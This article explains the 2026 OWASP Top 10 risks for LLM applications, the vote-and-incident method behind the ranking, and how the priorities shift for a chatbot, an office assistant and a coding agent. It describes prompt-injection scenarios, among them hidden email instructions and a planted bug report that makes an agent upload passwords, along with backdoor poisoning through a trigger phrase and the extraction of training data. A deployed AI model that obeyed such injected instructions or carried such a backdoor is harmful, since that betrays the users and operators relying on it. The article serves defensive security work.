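# Ranking the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLM applications by type of application

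## The OWASP list and its ten risks

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of ten security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security and is best known for an older top ten for web applications. It published the first LLM list in 2023, and the current edition, the third, is dated 3 August 2026. The list has a single order meant for every application. But a shop's chatbot and a programmer's coding agent can do very different things and harm very different people, so an organisation deciding what to fix first may need its own ranking.

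OWASP's GenAI Security Project maintains the list. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts with contributing to the latest edition and reports more than 30,000 project members on LinkedIn. The project's sponsors include companies that sell AI security products, such as WitnessAI. The guide is intended for developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers (OWASP, 2026). Each entry describes a risk, gives attack scenarios and suggests mitigations. A vote among practitioners mostly determines the ranking, and recorded incidents carry less weight.

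The document is awareness guidance, not a law or a certification, and OWASP is not a regulator. But auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP material as a baseline, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from Respan, a company that sells testing software for AI agents. A customer's security questionnaire may therefore ask a supplier about the ten categories long before any statute covers them.

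### The parts of an LLM application

An LLM application is software that sends text or other input to a large language model and uses what comes back. Much of its work is assembling that input. For a retailer's customer-service chatbot, for example, the developer writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions that customers do not see, to answer questions about orders, stay polite and never promise a refund above £50. When a customer types a question, the application searches the retailer's help pages for passages close in meaning to it and copies the best matches into the model's input. This step is known as retrieval or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). To search by meaning, the application uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar passages near one another, and keeps them in a vector store. The application also adds the earlier conversation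 and a description of each tool to the input. A tool is a function the model can call to read data or change something outside the conversation, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund.

The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and generates more tokens as a reply. If the reply is a request to use a tool, the application runs the tool, adds the result to the sequence and calls the model again. If the reply is an answer, the application shows it to the customer or passes it to another program. An agent is an LLM application that chooses and carries out several such tool calls.

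Conventional software can keep commands separate from data. In a parameterised database query, the programmer fixes the command in advance and supplies the customer's name separately, so whatever the customer types is treated only as a name. Language models have no equivalent. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* explains that the system prompt, the question, the retrieved documents and the tool results all arrive in one stream of tokens, with nothing to mark which parts the model should treat as instructions. Developers can label the parts, and model makers can train a model to favour the system prompt, but neither measure guarantees that it will. The model may still follow a sentence in a help page that looks like an instruction.

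A trust boundary is a line in a system where data passes between parts that engineers trust to different degrees. A system prompt and a stranger's web page belong on opposite sides of that line, but nothing enforces it inside the model's input. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP therefore advises developers to assume the boundary will eventually fail, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go.

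### The ten categories

Prompt Injection (LLM01) is input that makes a model behave in ways the developer did not intend. It is indirect when the input comes from a document, web page or tool result rather than from the user. For example, an office assistant that summarises email might process a message in which a stranger has used white text on a white background to hide an instruction to forward the last ten invoices. Instructions can also be hidden in images or audio files.

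Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) occurs when confidential, regulated or proprietary data reaches a channel not authorised for it. These channels include on-screen answers, logs, tool-call arguments and even response times. HackerDNA describes a November 2023 case that OWASP cites, in which prompts made of repeated tokens caused OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to emit more than 10,000 distinct passages memorised from its training data, for about $200 in fees. Most leaks are more ordinary, such as when someone connects retrieval to an over-shared drive and the application returns a file that should never have been indexed.

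Excessive Agency (LLM03) is the weakness that lets unexpected or manipulated model output cause a damaging action, whatever the reason for the bad output. OWASP traces it to tools with more functions than the job needs, accounts with more permissions than it needs, and actions that run without anyone's approval. For example, if an assistant only needs to read customer records but connects to the database through an account that can also delete them, a misunderstood request can erase a record even with no attacker involved.

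The Supply Chain category (LLM04) covers third-party components: base models, datasets, ordinary software packages, and adapters (small add-on files that modify a model). Model files in Python's pickle format, for example, can run arbitrary code when a program loads them. OWASP also describes "slopsquatting", in which attackers register in advance the plausible package names that coding assistants invent. A developer who accepts one of these suggestions installs the attackers' code.

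In Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05), an attacker corrupts data or the model to build in harmful behaviour. For example, an attacker might add examples to the data a bank uses to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular task), teaching it to clear any payment whose description contains a certain phrase. The model passes routine tests and misbehaves only when someone sends the phrase. A patch can't remove the fault, so the bank has to recheck its data, retrain the model or replace it.

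An application is vulnerable to Unbounded Consumption (LLM06) when it permits excessive and uncontrolled use of the model. This can cause an outage, run up a ruinous bill, or let someone train a copy of the model on its answers. One cheap request can trigger dozens of model calls, so a person who sends thousands of elaborate questions to the retailer's chatbot overnight spends little, while the retailer pays for all the calls. Capping the number of requests does not solve this, because some requests cost much more to process than others.

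Misinformation (LLM07) is output that is wrong, incomplete or unsupported, yet credible enough for a person or a program to act on. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer's assistant that reports a nonexistent vulnerability and files a critical ticket, and an engineer may then waste three hours on it. If a program handled the ticket instead, nobody would be there to notice the mistake.

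Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08) occurs when someone, without authorisation, extracts, infers or reconstructs material that the application gives the model but does not show to users, such as the system prompt, tool descriptions or internal policy text. For example, a customer who gets a retailer's chatbot to recite its refund rules learns which claims will pass without review. OWASP tells developers to assume that people can discover this material, to keep passwords and access tokens out of it, and not to rely on it alone to enforce permissions, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP.

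Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09) are flaws in the similarity search that decides which text the model receives. They matter most where several tenants (customer organisations) share one hosted system. HackerDNA notes that such a system often searches every tenant's documents before applying the access rules. The number of results and the search time can then reveal what another tenant has stored, even if no document is returned. Ordinary login and permission faults add to the risk. OWASP cites one in Milvus, a vector database, and one in RAGFlow, a retrieval program, both rated 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale.

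Improper Output Handling (LLM10) means failing to check or clean the model's output before another component uses it. If a web page renders a reply as HTML, a script inside the reply can run in the reader's browser. If a program pastes the reply into a database query, the reply can change the query. The 2026 edition also covers chat windows that automatically fetch any image linked in an answer, because the image's address can carry private data to an attacker's server.

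### Where the categories meet

Misinformation (LLM07) concerns whether the output's claims are accurate, while Improper Output Handling (LLM10) concerns what the application does with the output. Suppose the retailer's chatbot tells a customer that returns are free for 90 days when the limit is 30. The page displays the sentence safely, so only LLM07 applies. If the answer is instead accurate but repeats a product review containing a script, and the page runs the script, the risk is LLM10, and a more accurate model would not have prevented it. Developers address LLM07 by tying answers to current, authoritative sources and LLM10 by encoding and validating the output. OWASP does not always follow this distinction. Respan reports that the 2026 edition puts insecure code written by coding assistants under LLM10, though such code could also be considered wrong output, and that the invented package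 names used in slopsquatting fall under LLM04.

LLM01 concerns input that changes the model's behaviour, while LLM08 concerns hidden material that gets out. One incident often involves both, because an attacker uses an injection to extract the system prompt and then uses that prompt to write a better injection. The project's leads, Lambros and Wilson (2026), met this difficulty in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* when they had language models sort thousands of public incident reports into categories. They estimated from human checks that only 31% of the incidents filed under Hidden Context Exposure belonged there. Exposure can also happen without an injection. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks*, a paper on models that process private records, showed that a model which never repeats a secret word for word can still leak statistical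 signals about its hidden context through its answers.

The models did worse on Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, where Lambros and Wilson report that 13% of labels were correct. The models confused the category with Data and Model Poisoning, among others. Poisoning requires someone to have corrupted the data or the model, but a vector weakness can exist even when every document is genuine, as with the shared index, or when an attacker reconstructs a private text from its stored embedding.

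A document that an outsider has planted in a retrieval collection is harder to classify, because OWASP's poisoning entry extends to retrieval and its vector entry includes manipulated search results. A practical way to choose between them is by the fix required. If the owner has to remove the document and control who may add new ones, LLM05 is the better label. If the search needs permission checks or a separate index for each tenant, LLM09 fits better. If the document causes harm by giving the model instructions, the finding also belongs under LLM01.

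### Numbering across the editions

OWASP renumbers the categories whenever their order changes, so an identifier is ambiguous without its year. The 2025 edition came out on 18 November 2024. The table follows Respan's mapping and gives earlier names in brackets where they differed noticeably.

| 2026 | Category | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | LLM06 |
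| LLM03 | Excessive Agency | LLM06 | LLM08 |
| LLM04 | Supply Chain | LLM03 | LLM05 |
| LLM05 | Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 | LLM03 (Training Data Poisoning) |
| LLM06 | Unbounded Consumption | LLM10 | LLM04 (Model Denial of Service) |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | LLM09 | LLM09 (Overreliance) |
| LLM08 | Hidden Context Exposure | LLM07 (System Prompt Leakage) | none |
| LLM09 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08 | none |
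| LLM10 | Improper Output Handling | LLM05 | LLM02 (Insecure Output Handling) |
| within LLM06 | Model Theft | within LLM10 | LLM10 |
| split between LLM03 and LLM04 | Insecure Plugin Design | split between LLM06 and LLM03 | LLM07 |

Only Prompt Injection has kept the same number in every version of the list. A finding labelled LLM06 refers to leaked data under the 2023 list, an assistant with too much power under the 2025 list, and runaway costs under the 2026 list. OWASP's own form, LLM06:2026, includes the year and avoids this confusion, so it is the better choice for test reports and contracts. The older numbers are still in use. DeepStrike's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Vulnerabilities* found the 2025 entries still on OWASP's main web page for the list in November 2026, and Lambros and Wilson use the 2025 numbers in their analysis of the 2026 ranking.

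An old control may no longer cover its whole category, even after the category number is converted. The 2026 edition kept the same ten headings, renamed one, and added several newer attacks under them. LLM01 now includes instructions hidden in images, and LLM05 includes fine-tuning that removes a model's safety behaviour. A company that tested for System Prompt Leakage in 2025 may never have checked whether its chatbot reveals tool descriptions, which LLM08 now includes.

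### The model as component and as actor

In December 2025 the same project released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, which more than 100 contributors helped develop. The threats OWASP (2025) highlighted at its release included Agent Behavior Hijacking, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, and Identity and Privilege Abuse. Respan and Invicti both report that OWASP separates the two lists by the model's role. The LLM list applies when the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies when the model is an actor with tools it can call, memory that lasts between sessions, and effects on other systems.

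The retailer's chatbot is a component as long as it only uses the help pages to answer questions, because ordinary code decides what happens to each answer. A coding agent that picks up a bug report, edits files, runs commands and keeps notes for its next session is an actor. If a stranger plants an instruction in the bug report that makes the agent upload a password, the event falls under Prompt Injection and Excessive Agency in the LLM list, and under Agent Behavior Hijacking and Tool Misuse in the agentic list.

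Many systems fall between these two cases, and the documents overlap. Excessive Agency assumes a model with at least some power to act, and OWASP refers to the agentic list in that entry and in Unbounded Consumption. For systems near the boundary between them, OWASP advises reading both documents. For a coding agent, then, even a ranking of the ten LLM categories carefully tailored to the deployment is only part of the assessment.

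## What the published order measures

OWASP's order combines how important a group of practitioners think each risk is with how often the risk appears in public records of incidents. The practitioners' opinions count for three-quarters of the ranking. Neither measure estimates how much harm a failure would do to a particular organisation. Lambros and Wilson describe the method in their incident analysis, which they ran before OWASP published the list. They call the work exploratory and treat the published list as authoritative.

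### The vote and the incident records

About 29 people answered the practitioner survey, far fewer than the hundreds of experts OWASP credits with contributing to the edition. Respondents scored each candidate risk for importance, and the scores give each risk a median rank. Respondents decided for themselves how to weigh frequent, minor problems against rare, severe ones.

The survey's 20 candidates were the ten categories of the 2025 edition, six new risks, and four narrower risks that the working group had folded into existing categories. The group kept all six new risks off the published list, however well they did in the vote. One of them, Persistent Memory Poisoning, ranked fourth of the 20. In this attack, someone plants false information or instructions in the notes an application keeps between sessions. The attack has no entry of its own, so an organisation whose assistant has long-term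 memory has to look for it under other headings, such as Prompt Injection (LLM01).

Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 incident records from public databases and could label 6,639 of them. Of these, 6,297 were advisories and patch notes from three databases of software vulnerabilities (CVE, GitHub's advisory database and OSV). The other 342 came from AIAAIC, a database of harms and controversies involving AI, and read like news summaries, on subjects such as algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data for incidents to affect the ranking.

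### Sorting the incidents and correcting the counts

Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each assigned every incident to one of the 20 candidates or marked it out of scope. To check the labels' accuracy, one human reviewer reviewed 1,200 incidents, first without seeing the models' answers and then with them. The project also checked 323 classifications by hand.

These checks give two figures for each category. Precision is the share of incidents filed under a category that belong there. It ranged from 93% for Prompt Injection and Supply Chain (LLM04) to 13% for Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09). Recall is the share of incidents belonging to a category that the classifier files there. A simple correction multiplies the labelled count by precision and divides by recall. In a hypothetical example, the classifier files 100 incidents under a category with 60% precision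 and 30% recall. About 60 of them belong there, which is 30% of the category's true total, so the corrected count is about 200.

Lambros and Wilson's statistical model uses a range of plausible values for precision and recall, so each category gets a range of possible ranks. Most ranges span ten or more of the 20 positions. Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) has one of the narrower ranges, from roughly first to sixth.

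The human labels are uncertain. The reviewer's first, unaided label differed from the models' consensus in 75% of cases, and the reviewer ultimately overrode the consensus on 553 of the 1,200 incidents. There was only one reviewer, who was also an author of the ranking, so it is unknown how often a second expert would have agreed. The project also classified a separate set of 46 AI agent incidents, curated by another OWASP team, against the same 20 candidates, and only 26% of the labels matched.

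Lambros and Wilson nevertheless call the expert ranking robust. They compared the classifier behind the ranking with four other models, and none did better. Its ordering of the categories also closely matched the ordering in the human-labelled sample, with a rank correlation of 0.918, where 1 means identical. These tests show that a different classifier would probably have sorted the same records into much the same order, but not that the experts are right or that the records are representative. Three of the four other models had also labelled the corpus originally, and a newer model might do better. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6, after some refinement of the prompts, agreed with human labellers at least as well as they agreed with one another.

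### How the blend works

The method puts each risk's vote rank and incident rate on a common scale, measured in standard deviations above or below the average risk. It then adds 0.75 times the vote score to 0.25 times the incident score. The table shows four risks from a longer list, and all the numbers are invented.

| Invented risk | Vote score | Incident score | Calculation | Blended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
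| A | +1.2 | −0.8 | 0.90 − 0.20 | +0.70 |
| B | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0.45 + 0.15 | +0.60 |
| D | −0.8 | +1.4 | −0.60 + 0.35 | −0.25 |
| C | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.30 − 0.15 | −0.45 |

A risk that trails another by one unit in the vote needs a three-unit lead on incidents to tie with it. Risk A therefore ranks first overall even though it came last of the four on incidents. Risk D came last in the vote but first on incidents, which moves it past C but leaves it well below B.

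The real calculation runs 16,000 times, each time with a different plausible set of scores. If A's incident score were −1.4 in one run, its total would drop to +0.55 and B would lead. Counting how often each risk lands in each position shows which positions are stable. Lambros and Wilson found that the results support three tiers rather than ten separate ranks.

| Tier | Categories (2026 numbers) | Result across the runs |
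|---|---|---|
| Top pair | Prompt Injection (LLM01), Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) | In the top three in 99% and 95% of runs; which comes first depends on the method of blending |
| Middle band | Excessive Agency (LLM03), Supply Chain (LLM04), Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05) | Ranges overlap |
| Tail | Unbounded Consumption (LLM06), then LLM07 to LLM10 | LLM06 reaches the top five in about a third of runs, the other four in fewer than one in 20 |

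OWASP's published list numbers the last four categories from seventh to tenth, although the analysis could not determine their order. A team with time to fix only one of Misinformation (LLM07) and Improper Output Handling (LLM10) would therefore do better to choose based on its own application than on the published order.

The vote alone set the positions of Data and Model Poisoning, Unbounded Consumption, and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. Almost all the incidents in these categories come from one of the two kinds of database, so the analysts could not estimate how many incidents were missing. Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place in 2025 to sixth without any incident evidence to support the change. According to Respan, OWASP says Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third because both the votes and the incidents supported a higher rank.

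### Why the vote counts for more

According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders told readers of the 2026 document that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data should not overturn practitioners' judgement. They gave the data a quarter of the weight because that can move a risk by a tier when opinion and evidence are far apart, but cannot rewrite the list. Lambros and Wilson add that public databases miss more incidents in some categories than in others. Expert judgement is also needed because a warning list has to include attacks too new to have left a record, which only experts can identify.

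These are good reasons not to rank by incident counts alone, but weaker reasons to trust the vote. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that respondents may favour risks they have read about recently or anchor on the previous year's list. They measure the classifier's errors in detail but have no comparable measure of the voters' errors, so the evidence does not settle the choice of a three-to-one ratio. A bank with several years of its own incident reports might reasonably choose a different one.

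### How far the vote and the incidents agree

In OWASP's announcement of the list, Wilson said the project had tested "community expertise against thousands of real-world incidents". The test found little agreement between the two. Lambros and Wilson measured it with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They got 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Because the interval includes zero, the two rankings may agree no better than chance. The interval is wide partly because the comparison covers only 17 candidates, leaving out the three that only the vote placed.

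The largest disagreements involve five candidates. The table gives each one's median rank out of 20, with the 90% range in brackets.

| Candidate | Rank in the vote | Rank on incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent Memory Poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| MCP Tool Interface Exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponized LLM Abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

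MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way of connecting models to tools. Lambros and Wilson think the attacks on memory and on MCP connections are too new to have built up a public record. They say Weaponized LLM Abuse got a low vote because most of those incidents involve people using AI to do harm, rather than a weakness in an LLM application that someone could fix.

### Prompt injection and the "defense effect"

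Ranked on incidents alone, Prompt Injection would be twelfth of 20 candidates, outside the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the 2026 document's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". According to Invicti, the document calls this a "defense effect". The incident rank is uncertain, with a range from fourth to eighteenth, so the data are also compatible with a place in the top five.

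Defences could plausibly explain a low count, but the count may also be low because attackers rarely try, because their successful attacks do little damage, or because those attacks go unreported or are filed under another category. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many serious attempts applications face, and how often attacks succeed against similar applications with and without defences. Undefended applications should suffer many more successful attacks if defences explain the low count, but should mostly escape harm if the underlying risk is low. A database of published vulnerabilities cannot show which explanation is right, because it leaves out failed attempts.

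Some evidence on attempts comes from the public web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and added results from two services that scan internet-facing machines. They confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. In the main web sample, about eight pages per million were affected. Site operators wrote about 80% of the injections in that sample themselves, many of them to keep AI systems away from their content or to detect those systems. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. About 1,500 injections were attempts to manipulate someone's reputation.

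Google also searched a large public archive of web pages to see what real attackers are trying to achieve. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the results. A small number of injections tried to make an AI system send out private data, including one that asked for a computer's password file. Google saw few advanced attacks of the kind security researchers had published, and concluded that attackers were not yet using this research at scale. Low attacker effort probably explains part of the low count on the open web. Neither search covers private email or internal documents, where an attacker can target a particular organisation.

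Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work by running 5,200 trials in which 13 models processed web pages containing them. Smaller models that received a page as plain text followed the hidden instruction in up to 8% of trials. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. This gives the defense effect some support, since most attempts failed. But the injections were mostly crude, generic instructions, so the trials are weak evidence of how models would handle an attacker who studies one application and keeps trying.

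The labelling method may also undercount injections. Lambros and Wilson gave each incident a single category, although an injection often succeeds through a second weakness. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) had two people label 100 GitHub advisories using the 2025 edition, allowing more than one category for each. The two annotators agreed well (kappa 0.76). Supply Chain applied to 44% of the advisories, Excessive Agency to 20% and Prompt Injection to 18%, which puts injection third. More than a third of the advisories had more than one label. The sample is small and covers only open-source packages, but it suggests that injection's twelfth place depends partly on the single-category rule.

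Some evidence supports the defense effect and some supports rival explanations, but none of it shows how large the true risk is. The argument also needs care because it would fit any category with good defenses. Web developers have had decades of practice in cleaning output before a browser displays it, which might equally hold down the count for Improper Output Handling, yet that category fell to tenth.

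If defences are keeping the count low, they protect only the organisations that have them. A retailer that launches a chatbot without them can't infer from the public record that its chatbot is safe. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, so the defences may also become less effective.

### Misinformation and the harm records

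Misinformation has the opposite pattern, ranking second on incidents and thirteenth in the vote. The 2026 document treats this gap as a warning. It says that when a model's output triggers an action, a wrong answer becomes a wrong action, and "that failure lands more often than the vote assumes" (quoted by Invicti).

Lambros and Wilson trace the high rank to a large volume of deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation in the AIAAIC database. A faked speech by a politician causes real harm, but it involves no malfunction in the retailer's chatbot, and tying the chatbot's answers to better sources would not have prevented it. Because most of the records behind the rank are of this kind, the count is poor evidence about wrong answers that an LLM application gives in ordinary use.

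The published order may also depend heavily on an assumption. For 16 of the 20 candidates, the project had no direct measurement of recall for the harm records, so the model starts by assuming that the classifier finds about 1% of them. The project had no measurement of precision for these records either, so the model starts from an average of 50%. Under the simple correction described earlier, each labelled harm record would then stand for about 50 incidents (0.5 ÷ 0.01), while a software advisory in a category with 90% precision and 60% recall would stand for 1.5. If the true recall for harm records were 20%, each would stand for only 2.5.

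Lambros and Wilson do not name the 16 candidates, so Misinformation may not be among them. If it is, it would rise further in the ranking than most because of its share of the harm records. Its range of first to fifth is narrow, which suggests that the count is high enough to withstand considerable uncertainty. But that range holds only if the starting assumptions are reasonable, and the paper's robustness tests changed the classifier but not these assumptions. Rerunning the model with recall at 5% and 20%, and once with no harm records, would show how much Misinformation's second place depends on recall and those records.

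Classification errors are another possible cause. The models classified 863 incidents as Weaponized LLM Abuse, a candidate that overlaps with Misinformation. Only 342 harm records exist, so at least 521 of those incidents came from software databases, where deepfake scandals should be rare. Lambros and Wilson also report that the classifier behind the ranking puts too many incidents under Misinformation and Sensitive Information Disclosure, and never marks any as out of scope. About 38% of the human-labelled sample was out of scope. They argue that their corrections leave the order intact, and their tests support this for the corpus as a whole. But all 323 hand checks of precision used software records, so the correction is least reliable for the harm records.

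The incident data do not establish that Misinformation is the second most common failure in LLM applications, but the vote that placed it thirteenth may still have ranked it too low. An organisation can get better evidence than either by checking a sample of its own application's answers against the correct ones.

### The limits of a single order

Software advisories make up 95% of the labelled corpus. They describe flaws in packages that other people install and need to know when to update. A company that runs a hosted service can often fix a flaw on its own servers without telling anyone, and a company whose internal assistant shows salaries to the wrong employee has little reason to report it to a vulnerability database. The corpus therefore has few records of either kind of system. It also has little data on harm to users, which comes mainly from the 342 news-based records. No vulnerability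 database will record that the retailer's chatbot told a customer the wrong returns period and the customer lost £60.

The incident counts also aren't divided by the number of applications that could have had an incident. A category may have few incidents because the weakness is rare, or because few applications have the feature it affects. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, for example, are ninth on the list. They can't occur in an application without a vector store, but they could be among the most serious risks for an office assistant that searches many customers' documents in one shared index.

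An incident also counts once whether it exposed one record or a million. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index of more than 7,000 incidents, grades severity, so a ranking that accounts for it should be possible. Accounting for severity could make a large difference. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 41 vulnerabilities in which the model plays a part in the attack. Most other flaws in LLM software were conventional, such as unsafe file handling. The 41 had on average 28.8% more critical cases than LLM software in general.

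In 20 of those 41 cases, the application executed code or an expression that the model had generated. OWASP would usually class this as Improper Output Handling, which it ranks tenth, or Excessive Agency, which it ranks third. Tenth may be about right for the retailer's chatbot, which only displays text. But a coding agent routinely runs the code it writes, so its owner would be unwise to leave Improper Output Handling until last.

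A security team that wants a more relevant count can start from the project's own data. Lambros and Wilson have published all 6,639 labels and the text of 6,142 incidents, so the team could count only the incidents involving systems like its own. Details are hard to verify because the records carry no identifiers that link back to the original databases. The data also leave out private failures that no one reported, so the team would have to look for those in its own logs and complaints.

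## Types of application and the guidance written for each

People usually sort LLM applications by who uses them. A consumer application is one that the public uses, including a company's customer-service chatbot. An enterprise application is a product that a supplier sells to organisations and that works on their business data, often for several tenants. An internal tool is one that an organisation sets up for its own staff.

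These labels are somewhat useful because they indicate whether the operator knows who its users are and whether a contract specifies who pays for a failure. A company can fire an employee who abuses an internal tool, but a retailer may never learn who sent its chatbot an abusive message. However, the label "internal tool" covers both a tool that suggests titles for slides and one that runs commands on the company's servers.

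The word "consumer" has a second meaning in this field. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS (2024), uses "consumer applications" for ready-made services aimed at home or non-professional users, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. A shop's own chatbot falls outside that definition because the shop built it, even though consumers use it.

### Six properties of a deployment

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes a deployment as a combination of six parts: the model, the context (the prompt and the process that assembles the input), the data sources, the tools, the authority the system holds, and human oversight. Two companies can use the same model and face very different risks because the other five parts differ. Based on their reading of the literature rather than on measurements, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang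 judge that tool access and authority often predict risk better than model size does.

Their description covers what goes into the model and what it can do, but gives less detail on what happens to its answers. Two of the OWASP categories, Misinformation (LLM07) and Improper Output Handling (LLM10), depend mainly on what happens to those answers. To rank the ten categories, it helps to rearrange the six parts into six properties: who can supply input, what data the system can reach, what it can change, where its output goes, who relies on the answer, and who oversees it. The choice of model still matters because some models resist injection better than others, but it mostly affects how often an attack succeeds.

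Anyone whose text may reach the model can supply input, whether or not they have an account. For an assistant that reads email, that means anyone who knows the address. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, the opening chapter of the AI Exchange guide, describes retrieval as a "second, mostly invisible input channel", because users see only their own question while the model also receives whatever the search has selected. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that in a software repository, instructions can arrive in code comments, tests, bug reports, build logs and the descriptions of third-party packages.

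A system can reach whatever data its account has permission to read, which may be far more than its designer intended. OWASP warns that a vector store rarely enforces the source system's document-by-document permissions. Deleting a document or withdrawing someone's access to it doesn't automatically remove the copied passages, embeddings or cached answers, so an employee who loses access to a salary folder may still be able to get its contents from the assistant.

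The system can affect messages, files, database records, money and access rights, and it matters whether someone can reverse its changes. A draft in the wrong folder is a nuisance, but nobody can recall a confidential attachment once an outsider has opened it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also count merging code, publishing content and making payments as hard to undo.

Output can go to a person's screen, a web page, a log, another program or a stranger's inbox. The linked images that LLM10 covers are easy to miss because they can send data out even if the developer gave the application no tool for doing so.

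How well an answer can be checked depends on who or what uses it. A programmer can find many of the mistakes in generated code by running tests. A customer who asks a shop's chatbot about returns probably doesn't know the policy well enough to spot a mistake. A program that acts on an answer checks only for the problems its developer anticipated.

Oversight depends on whether someone can see an action in advance, stop it, and later work out what happened. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ask whether the user sees a faithful preview of the proposed action. Suppose a coding agent asks for permission to run the tests, and the programmer agrees without knowing that an attacker has added a line to the test script that uploads the company's passwords. The approval step does not prevent the theft. To trace the cause afterwards, the company will need a record of the model version, retrieved documents, tool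 calls and approvals.

OWASP takes the same approach to the label "agentic". It treats agency as a spectrum, starting with systems as simple as a camera that opens a door, and advises looking at the underlying properties: whether the model can trigger actions, whether untrusted data comes in, whether the system keeps a memory, and whether its actions can send data out. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list, Wilson likewise recommends controlling what systems can "access, decide and do".

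### Three example deployments

The retailer chatbot is a consumer application. It answers questions from the retailer's help site and can look up orders but not refund them. Its model comes from an outside supplier.

The office assistant is an enterprise application. A software company sells it to many firms and runs it for all of them on one hosted system. The assistant reads each firm's mail and documents and can send messages from an employee's account. Each firm decides whether the employee must approve a message before the assistant sends it.

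The coding agent is a tool that a company sets up for its own programmers. A programmer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug that a customer has reported. The agent reads files, runs commands on a command line and writes changes to the company's source code repositories. A second programmer reviews the changes before release, but nobody approves each command.

| Property | Retailer chatbot | Office assistant | Coding agent |
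|---|---|---|---|
| Who can supply input | Any visitor, and staff who edit the help site | Employees, and anyone who can email them or share a document with them | Programmers, and anyone who can file a bug report or publish a package the agent reads |
| What data it can reach | Help pages and order records | The mail and documents of every customer firm | Source code, and any passwords or keys on the machine |
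| What it can change | Nothing | It can send messages in an employee's name | Files, repositories, and whatever its commands can affect |
| Where its output goes | The customer's browser | The employee's screen and other people's inboxes | The command line, the repositories and eventually the finished product |
| Who relies on the answer | Customers, who usually can't check it | Employees and the people they write to | Programmers, and later the customers who run the software |
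| Who oversees it | Nobody during the chat | The employee, if the firm requires approval | The reviewer, for finished changes only |

Some of these entries depend on details that a product description would leave out. For example, if the chatbot's look-up tool accepts any order number the model supplies, one customer may be able to get another's address. Ordinary code that limits the tool to the logged-in customer's orders prevents this, however thoroughly the attacker has manipulated the model.

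### Which properties make each category possible

The table below gives the main condition for each category and a situation in which the risk is absent or small. The conditions are inferences from OWASP's category descriptions and do not come from an OWASP table.

| Category | Main property | Condition | Absent or small when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection (LLM01) | Who can supply input | Someone untrusted can get text, images or audio into the model's input | Only trusted people write everything the model reads |
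| Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) | What data it can reach, and where output goes | Someone who receives the output is not entitled to all the data | Every recipient may already see everything the model can reach |
| Excessive Agency (LLM03) | What it can change, and who oversees it | Output can trigger a damaging action | The application has no tools, or only narrow ones that read |
| Supply Chain (LLM04) | None of the six | The application uses outside models, data or software | Never absent in practice |
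| Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05) | Who can supply input | Someone untrusted can alter training data, stored documents or the model | The owner trains nothing and controls every stored document, which leaves the supplier's own training |
| Unbounded Consumption (LLM06) | Who can supply input | Users or loops can run up costs that the owner pays | Each user is known and has a spending limit |
| Misinformation (LLM07) | Who relies on the answer | A person or program acts on an answer without checking it | A competent person checks every answer against a source |
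| Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08) | What data it can reach, and where output goes | The hidden text would help an attacker | The hidden text holds no secrets and enforces no rules |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09) | What data it can reach | The application finds data by similarity search | The application has no vector store |
| Improper Output Handling (LLM10) | Where output goes | A browser, database, command line or other program processes the output | The application displays the output only as plain text |

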